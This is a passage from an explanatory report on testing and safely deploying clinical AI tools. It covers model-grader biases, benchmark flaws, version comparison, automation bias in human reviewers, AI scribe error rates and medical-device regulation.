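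Good overall agreement between a model grader and clinicians can hide a specific weakness. The grader in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) matched a majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers, but agreement on the type of error was only 83% for omissions and 73% for hallucinations. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three model graders agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians about whether a chatbot gave in to a simulated patient. But the panel never used the category "avoidance", which the clinicians applied to 5.3% and 10.5% of conversations. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

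Omissions are particularly hard for model graders to detect. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, and checked whether a model grader scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the graders succeeded on 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several graders did not solve this.

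The model did better when it listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean notes. If a hospital used a grader with that detection rate and it found no omissions in 300 notes, the true omission rate could still be about 2.7%, not 1%. The paper is a preprint from a company, Composo, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The method is easy to copy for a medication list, because ordinary code can often extract the medicines from the record and check the list for each one.

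Model graders can be too lenient or too strict. All four in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, while the panel in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) was stricter than clinicians on safety. They also have known biases:

- They may favour an answer because of its position when they compare two. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the size of this effect at 5% to 15%. Testers can randomise the order or score each answer alone.
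- They tend to prefer longer answers, by 10% to 20%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this bias differs between model families, so a correction for one grader may not work for another.
- They tend to prefer outputs from their own model family, by 10% to 25%, which is a reason to choose a grader from a different one.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same biases in graders that also read images. Repeating the grading won't reveal these biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. A hospital can check a grader by having pharmacists grade a few hundred of the same lists, including some with planted errors of each type.

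### When the test itself is wrong

Automatic tests can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Each problem comes from a real open-source project. The model must change the code without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems, each reviewed by three engineers.

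For the audit, published in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and another 5.1% had various other faults.

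The 59.4% applies only to the problems the engineers examined, which were ones a model had struggled with. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. Tests that accept bad code are the greater danger for pump software, but this selection made the audit unlikely to find them, since a model would usually pass them.

Answer keys written by people also have faults. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultations they described. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average per note was 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A hospital should therefore have a second person check each expected answer and read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

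OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the problems during training. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has since audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after the best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

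Even a sound public benchmark can't replace a local test. It usually measures a model rather than the complete system a hospital buys, its cases differ from the hospital's records, and its average score may count a fatal error the same as a trivial one. But public scores are an easy way to draw up a shortlist, since a model that does badly on medical questions is probably not worth weeks of a pharmacist's time. They can also reveal a loss between versions, as with Olmo 3's lower score on medical examination questions. Scores on private, recently written questions are the most useful for both purposes.

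### Comparing an old version with a new one

Suppose the hospital runs an old and a new version of the tool on the same 1,000 records. The new version gets 30 records wrong that the old one got right, and 20 right that the old one got wrong, so its accuracy is one percentage point lower.

Only the 50 changed results help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time. The result is therefore not a statistically clear decline, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points. A split of 33 to 17 would have been clear by the usual standard, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

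Somebody still has to read all 30 new errors. Perhaps 27 give a brand name where the hospital wants the generic one, and three give ten times the correct dose. Twenty corrected headings would not make up for three dosing errors that serious, so the hospital should reject the version or block the error with ordinary code.

Some of the 50 changes may have nothing to do with the new version. In the server experiment by Xin and colleagues, load alone changed 2.5% of answers, which would be 25 in 1,000. The hospital can estimate this background variation by running the old version twice.

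A fixed set of test records also becomes less informative with use. If the vendor sees the 30 errors and tunes the model until they disappear, the score will rise even if the tool does no better on new patients. The hospital should keep some records that the vendor never sees and add new ones for each major test.

### Deciding when to test again

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, so error-free results from the old version don't count towards the new one's total. With weekly updates, the hospital would have to check about 30,000 lists from each version within a week to show that its error rate was below 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, it would have to accept fewer updates or make a weaker claim.

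If a provider offers a dated version of a model, the hospital should specify, or "pin", that version so that the provider doesn't switch it to a newer one without notice. But pinning doesn't necessarily keep the server software the same, and server software caused Anthropic's faults in 2025. The hospital could run the same 20 records through the system every day and investigate if the answers change more than usual.

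Providers also retire old models, including pinned ones, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4.1. Grading 300 new records at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, and the replacement may fail its first test, so testing has to start months before the shutdown.

Performance can also fall when only the patients change. Suppose the tool makes serious errors on 0.5% of short records and 4% of long ones. If 5% of records are long, the overall rate is about 0.7%. If the hospital opens a ward for patients with complex conditions and the share of long records rises to 30%, the rate becomes about 1.6%. Staff can detect such drift by comparing each month's records with the test sample on properties such as length, age group, ward and number of medicines.

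They should also grade a random sample of lists from daily use, because people report only the errors they notice. If 2% of lists contain a serious error, a weekly sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one such list, rising to 98% over four weeks. Small samples can therefore reveal a large rise in serious errors fairly quickly, but not a rise from 1 in 10,000 lists to 1 in 5,000.

| What has happened | What to test |
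|---|---|
| A new or retuned model | A fresh random sample, the hard cases, and the old records compared one by one |
| A change to the prompt template, documents or tools | The old records, plus cases that depend on the change |
| A fault at the provider, or unusual changes in the daily answers | The old records, plus a sample of lists written since the fault began |
| A new patient group or record format | A random sample of the new records, before staff use the tool on them |
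| A serious error in use | Similar records at once, and the full test after a correction |

The hospital also needs a rule for when to withdraw the tool, such as after one confirmed tenfold overdose that passed all the checks. It can follow that rule at short notice only if pharmacists can still write the lists themselves, which takes staff time and regular practice.

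## How well people check generated work

The last safeguard on the medication tool is the pharmacist who approves each list. Most professional rules similarly rely on a qualified person to review the output and take responsibility for it. Developers of medical AI tools expect physicians to do this for every output (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, *First, do NOHARM*, 2025), even though the models can't reliably signal when they are unsure. High accuracy can make the remaining errors more dangerous, because people who rarely see a mistake are more likely to accept one.

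### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how well any real product performs.

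Anchoring is a related effect, in which a person who starts from a draft stays too close to it. A pharmacist who reads "10 mg" in a draft tends to ask whether that dose is reasonable, instead of working out the dose from the record as they would have to without the draft. A wrong but common dose can therefore go unnoticed. Anchoring also makes omissions even harder to notice.

Generated text also lacks some of the cues that reviewers use. When a colleague writes a list in a hurry, it often has abbreviations, gaps or untidy layout, and the reader slows down. A model writes doubtful lines as neatly as the others. This fluency could plausibly increase automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this among its studies.

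*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) points out that engineers normally check code while they write it, but have to check generated code afterwards, without having worked through the reasoning. The paper calls the extra effort a "verification tax".

Reviewers may also lose the skill that checking requires. A pharmacist who only approves lists gets little practice writing them, and a trainee might never learn how. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises this concern for diagnosis, but it relies largely on viewpoint papers and surveys, which can't show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

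### Physicians with correct and incorrect advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

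Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

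In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a model's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Those 23 made up nearly one in five of the 128 final errors.

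Physicians were much more likely to give up a correct answer when the model's citations seemed to support its wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. A passage about the right disease or medicine can seem to support an answer without containing the fact that settles the question.

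The exact percentages are uncertain because those last groups are small and depended on the physicians' judgements rather than random assignment. Some of the overall gain may also have come from thinking about the question a second time. Still, physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%), well above the 1 in 10 that HSE typically assumes for an operator's failures.

Wu and colleagues found that physicians often left out valuable recommendations that an AI model had given them. In their randomised study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases based on real requests for specialist advice: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI, but the assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had included the recommendations they left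 out, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's. A reviewer can therefore fail by leaving out good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. The study scored written plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that, in an earlier trial, physicians using GPT-4 made safer decisions but spent more time on each case.

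### Programmers with a generated review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested anchoring on 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The researchers planted faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews: 24 written from scratch, 24 that started from a GPT-4 review, and 24 that started from a complete list of the planted faults, which the developers believed a model had written.

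| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4 review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

The GPT-4 reviews already listed 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who received them added very few. They mostly looked at the lines the model had commented on. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mainly minor. The differences in time taken were not statistically significant and give no sign that a generated review saves time.

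GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably list more of the faults. That would move the result towards the third row of the table, but a developer who checks only the places the model flags would still miss any faults it left out. More recent evidence on time is not encouraging either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company, in which developers acted on many automated comments but the changes took longer to complete.

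Developers also seem to like seeing a tool's review first, even though it anchors them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, generally preferred this to a tool that waited for questions. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers were often worried that overreliance was making reviews shallower. They had found helpful strategies for the other severe problems they reported, but not for this one.

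### How many errors remain

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on both the tool and the person:

remaining errors = errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught)

Suppose the medication tool makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 lists and the pharmacist catches 80% of them, leaving four. The vendor then releases a version that makes only 10. If the pharmacist has come to trust the tool and now catches 50%, five remain, so patients are slightly worse off even though the tool makes half as many serious errors. To keep the number at four or below, the pharmacist has to catch at least 60%.

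Attention is harder to maintain when errors are rare. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each generated clinical note, so suppose a pharmacist needs five minutes per list. A serious error then comes up about once every four hours of checking with the old version, and about once every eight hours, a full working day, with the new one.

The fall from 80% to 50% is an assumption. None of the trials above measured how a reviewer's attention changes as a tool improves, so the hospital would have to measure this in its own pharmacists before and after an update.

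### The competence shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the same problem in safety engineering, where reviewers look for hazards that an analysis has missed. The "shadow" is the set of possibilities that people stop considering after reading a generated analysis.

Siddique divides an engineer's competence into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, such as the physics of the system and how its faults spread
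- knowledge of safety standards and approval procedures
- experience of how systems fail in operation
- understanding of the context, since the same robot movement may be harmless in a supervised factory and critical in the home of someone with dementia
- judgement of severity and likelihood, which people develop by comparing predictions with outcomes

Siddique argues that language models are good at work that depends on standards and documentation but lack the last three dimensions. An engineer who starts from a model's analysis may therefore overlook the hazards that take human experience to recognize.

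In the paper's example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. When the person reviews the model's analysis, four effects reduce the chance of finding the rest. The draft narrows the person's view of what counts as a hazard (a factor of 0.8), most of the time goes on checking what is already there (0.3), the person drops some findings that the model doesn't share (0.7), and managers shorten the schedule because the draft arrived so quickly (0.6). Multiplying the factors gives 0.10, so the share of hazards found is

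0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

This is 17 points lower than the person would have achieved alone. The paper compares four ways of combining person and model:

| Arrangement | Hazards found | Condition for no loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and a person reviews | 68% | The model alone must find nearly as many hazards as the person |
| People and model work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 88% | Nobody sees the model's analysis early, and everyone has enough time |
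| A person does the analysis and the model only formats and cross-references it | 84% | None of the safety reasoning passes to the model |
| A person does a full analysis, then the model looks for gaps | 90% | The first analysis keeps its full time |

Some of these figures need correcting. For the first arrangement, the paper says the model must find at least 74% of the hazards, but its formula gives 84%. The 88% for separate work assumes three people, while the other figures assume one. With one person, the formula gives 84%, which is less than that person finds alone. That can't be right, because adding the model's findings can't shorten the list. The 90% leaves out time pressure, which the paper says applies to the first analysis. If a tighter schedule made the person 10% less effective, the result would fall to 84%.

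The arrangements and formulas are theoretical, and Siddique states that nobody has measured the factors in safety engineering. The paper cites effects measured in other work, including a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

The code review experiment allows a rough check of Siddique's first three factors. Developers working alone found about half of the planted faults. Those who started from the GPT-4 review found about 14% of the faults it had missed ((0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58), or a little over a quarter of the unaided rate. Siddique's three factors, without the shortened schedule, would reduce detection to about a sixth of the unaided rate, so the assumed effect is somewhat stronger than the measured one. The true effect of anchoring may be weaker still, because the faults that GPT-4 missed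 were probably harder for people too.

### Ways to make review work better

Having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the draft has the strongest theoretical support, and Tufano and colleagues recommend it for code. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered before seeing the model's answer, and some still abandoned a correct answer after seeing it. The hospital could reduce this risk by sending disagreements to a third person instead of letting the pharmacist quietly change the first answer.

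Links to source passages help only if the pharmacist checks that the passages support the dose. Explanations are not a reliable substitute for this check. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased advice.

A warning about individual cases can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. Other models may also detect deliberate errors more easily than mistakes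 they would make themselves.

Checks done by ordinary code don't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose 8 of the tool's 20 serious errors are doses that differ from the record. Code can block all 8 before the pharmacist sees the lists, which leaves 12. A pharmacist who catches 80% of those misses 2.4 on average, compared with 4 without the code. Even a pharmacist who catches only two thirds of the 12 misses 4 on average, the same as before.

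Planted errors mainly show whether the other measures are working. If the hospital adds 50 lists with known errors to the normal work and the pharmacists catch 40, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 11 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 50%. Somebody has to make sure no planted list reaches a ward. The trials above didn't test whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert.

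They didn't test a second reviewer either. If two pharmacists each catch 80% of errors independently, together they miss 4%, or an average of 0.8 out of 20 errors. If both find the same errors hard to spot, the second may catch almost none that the first missed. Two people who start from the same draft are likely to miss some of the same errors, so the second should ideally work from the record instead of the draft.

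The times below are for 1,000 lists and are in addition to about 83 hours for an ordinary review. They assume ten minutes to write a list and one minute to follow its links.

| Remedy | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent work first | Strong in theory, mixed in trials | About 167 hours |
| Links to source passages | Better accuracy overall, but less resistance to wrong answers that seem supported | About 17 hours |
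| Case-by-case warnings | One randomised trial with a moderate benefit | Seconds per list, plus three more model runs |
| Checking by program | Certain for errors that code can define exactly, none for others | Seconds per list, after days or weeks of development |
| Planted errors | Measures the catch rate; effect on attention untested here | About 4 hours for 50 lists, plus preparation |
| Second reviewer | Depends on how independent the two reviewers are | About 83 hours |

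## Use in clinical records and medical advice

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Like the medication tool, it relies on a professional to read and approve each draft. But the draft is based on a conversation that has already ended when the professional starts checking it.

### From the conversation to the record

In a hypothetical consultation, a patient takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure medicine. The doctor suggests 10 mg, then decides to wait for a blood test. The patient mentions that his wife takes warfarin, a blood thinner. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a language model summarises the transcript under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor approves the draft, and other clinicians and software later rely on the note as fact.

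| Stage | What can go wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | A misheard drug or dose; a sentence invented during a pause; words assigned to the wrong speaker | Replaying that part of the recording; comparing drugs and doses with existing prescriptions |
| Summary | The plan has the 10 mg that the doctor withdrew; the wife's warfarin becomes the patient's; the blood test is missing | Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note |
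| Draft entry | The tool writes an examination that never took place | A template that allows empty sections; code that blocks examination findings for telephone calls |
| Approval | The doctor skims a tidy draft and signs it | Noting the dose and plan before reading the draft |
| Later use | Another clinician or tool copies the error | A label on AI-drafted notes, with a link to the transcript |

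An error can also enter before speech recognition begins. If an interpreter makes a mistake, the note can match the interpreter's words exactly and still misreport the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes in simulated visits. One carried 11 of 20 interpreter mistakes into the notes, and the other carried 12.

### Errors in drafted notes

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found confirmed errors in nearly a third of the 565 notes they produced. The consultations were a mix of UK primary care with actors as patients, US clinic visits and scenarios the team wrote. A model searched the notes for possible errors and discarded the unimportant ones, then two models from different companies tried to refute each of the remaining 5,898. An error counted as confirmed if both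 models upheld it, or if they disagreed and a third model upheld it.

This process confirmed 618 findings, many of them duplicates, in 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The errors were concentrated in medicines and allergies, invented patient details and invented examinations. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note recorded the patient's rash under physical examination. In another consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

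The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital installation might supply. Records would have prevented the invented identities and dates, and excluding these lowers the rate to 24.8%.

The rate also depends on what the reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the candidates under two instructions. It confirmed 9.3% when told to refute a candidate wherever it reasonably could, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error, depending on the standard. A buyer therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless both used the same standard.

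Hallucination rates also depend on whether sentences or notes are counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from generated notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a note of 30 sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one, which is close to one note in three. Asgari's team judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

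Physicians who used a scribe in practice rated fewer errors as dangerous. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and assessed 356 of the drafts. They counted as an omission anything missing from the draft that they would have put in the note without the tool. They found omissions in 18.0% of the assessed drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%.

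The physicians also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if it stayed in the note. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5, such as a wrong dose in the plan or an instruction to start aspirin that the physician had not given. The physicians were volunteers judging their own visits from memory, so they may have missed errors.

Taylor and colleagues also had editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians had left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. If serious errors were equally common in edited and unedited notes, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. That number could be lower, because physicians may have left the good drafts alone. The total number of notes entering the record with a serious error could be higher than 60, because a physician can edit a note and still miss the error.

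When Ontario, Canada, tested AI scribes for doctors, evaluators gave every vendor seeking approval the same two simulated recordings, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Of the 20 approved scribes, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, 9 invented content, and 17 missed details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

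Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, since one hard-to-hear drug name could explain all 12 wrong drugs. The test could also have made the products look better than they are, because vendors generated their notes offline and could have run each recording several times. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025.

In the simulated medication histories in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that processed video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 details wrong (2%). Its errors included recording a prawn allergy as "no known allergies" and a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg. At that rate, if errors were independent, a history with 20 details would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one error. Comparing the note with the patient's existing prescriptions could catch a wrong strength,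 but not an allergy that nobody had recorded before.

### Time and workload

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to use one of two AI scribes or work as usual for two months. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, average time per note fell by 41 seconds with the scribe Nabla and by 18 seconds in the control group, a net saving of 23 seconds. The other scribe, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, brought no significant change.

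The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which lowers the average time saved. If the whole saving with Nabla came from visits where physicians used it, they would have saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits. Physicians in both groups reported less burnout and said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

A smaller randomised trial at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, gave 66 clinicians access to a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in burnout. Time on notes fell by 21 minutes and out-of-hours work by 30 minutes, though the summary doesn't give the period either figure covers.

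The largest comparison, which was not randomised, covered more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports a reduction of 16 minutes a day, or 10%, in documentation time, but no significant difference in the time clinicians spent on records after hours. The researchers doubt that such a small reduction explains the drop in burnout seen in other studies. Clinicians may feel less burnt out because they can look at the patient instead of a screen. They also inevitably know they have the tool, so they may report less burnout because they expect it to help.

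Pooling the research doesn't settle whether AI reduces health care professionals' documentation time or burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, estimates that documentation time falls by 0.24 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. For burnout, the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no effect.

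### General chat tools and the Veterans Affairs review

Clinicians also use general chat tools to draft notes, summarise records and answer clinical questions. They write the prompts themselves, and small differences in wording can change the answer. One nurse might ask whether a patient on ramipril can take ibuprofen, while another pastes in the record and asks what to give for a headache. Only the first question points to the interaction between the two drugs, which can damage the kidneys, so the answer to the second may omit it. Even identical questions can get different answers, because of the sampling and server effects described earlier. A hospital can test for both problems by asking each of its common questions several times, in several wordings, and having a pharmacist check whether the advice itself differs, not just the phrasing.

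The health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) allows staff to use two generative AI chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. On 15 January 2026, the department's inspector general published a memorandum about a potential risk to patients. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and that officials had introduced the chat tools without coordinating with its National Center for Patient Safety.

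The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on 11 June. It describes an application where staff shared 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes. The VA already classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not apply these requirements to the chat tools, although staff used them for much the same work. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text.

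The VA did not centrally evaluate the shared prompts. Each prompt can produce different errors, so each would need its own test. Showing that a prompt's serious error rate is below 1% takes 300 cases without a serious error, so testing all 79 clinical prompts would take 23,700 cases. It would be more practical to approve a few prompts and test those. The inspectors did something similar when they used Copilot Chat to review interviews and documents. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the source material.

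VA OIG also searched the system staff use to report medical errors and near misses, and found no mention of AI among its roughly 180,000 submissions a year. This is weak evidence of safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which records staff had written with the help of a chat tool. If a patient received the wrong dose because of an AI-generated summary, staff might well have reported a medication error without knowing its cause.

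After the memorandum, the VA gave patient safety staff a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The June report recommended that the VA define permitted clinical uses, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to chat tools, and add AI risks to existing safety programmes. The VA accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027 for all three.

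### Relief for staff and errors that nobody logs

The case for scribes is strongest where staff are overloaded. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto quoted in JMIR, says a scribe lets him make eye contact with patients and gets him home 30 minutes earlier. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout across six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though the study did not assign clinicians at random. Exhausted clinicians make mistakes too, and all the clinician-written notes described in the section on testing had material discrepancies.

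However, the comparisons with human notes that Fox and colleagues cite do not favour AI scribes. In a study by a vendor's staff, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of scribe notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. In a second study, blinded raters scored eleven scribes lower than eighteen human note-takers on every aspect of quality they rated, across five standard cases.

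Time savings are also easier to measure than errors. Software automatically records how long a doctor spends on notes, but an error is counted only if somebody notices it, traces it to the AI scribe and reports it. The UCLA trial used surveys to assess accuracy, did not audit the notes, and recorded one mild safety event. Some of the time saved could therefore come from physicians doing less checking.

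If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as in the Davis pilot, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get roughly one such draft a day. Based on the five-institution study, the tool would save that doctor about 16 minutes a day. It is worth using only if the doctor reliably finds the error and takes less time to find it than the tool saves.

The studies suggest that AI scribes save a modest amount of time on average and probably reduce reported burnout, though their drafts still need careful reading. They do not show whether patients are better or worse off, because none followed errors from signed notes to later treatment. A hospital that adopts a scribe could start to fill this gap by keeping each draft with its signed note, labelling both, and auditing a random sample every month.

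### When a note-taking tool is a medical device

In the European Union, how a tool is regulated depends largely on what it does with the conversation. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software with a medical purpose. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it is in class IIa or higher, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it. Most other medical software is in class I, where the manufacturer assesses its own product.

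This classification also determines whether the EU's AI Act treats the tool as high-risk. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an AI medical tool is generally high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and also requires assessment by a notified body.

Some lawyers and manufacturers have argued that a scribe is not a medical device if it only drafts entries for a doctor to confirm. Others argue that the scribe influences care because later treatment depends on the note. Legal 500 cites recent activity by the Swedish Medical Products Agency as a sign that opinion is moving towards the second view, though the debate continues. The first view assumes that doctors check every draft carefully, and the evidence on how they review drafts favours the second. A tool can also change category when a vendor adds a feature.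 The case for treating a scribe as a device is weak if it only produces a transcript, but becomes strong if it also suggests a diagnosis or dose.

Manufacturers have more time to comply with the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, which the industry had opposed, but the European Commission can limit duties that overlap with the MDR.

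US law regulates medical software according to its intended use, whether or not it is generative. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, applies this test. A scribe that only drafts notes will therefore usually fall outside FDA review, while a chatbot that advises patients on doses cannot rely on the exclusion for software that advises professionals. Being able to review the basis for a recommendation does not always prevent mistakes, since physicians in the skin-condition experiment described in the previous section could read the cited passages and still gave up correct answers.

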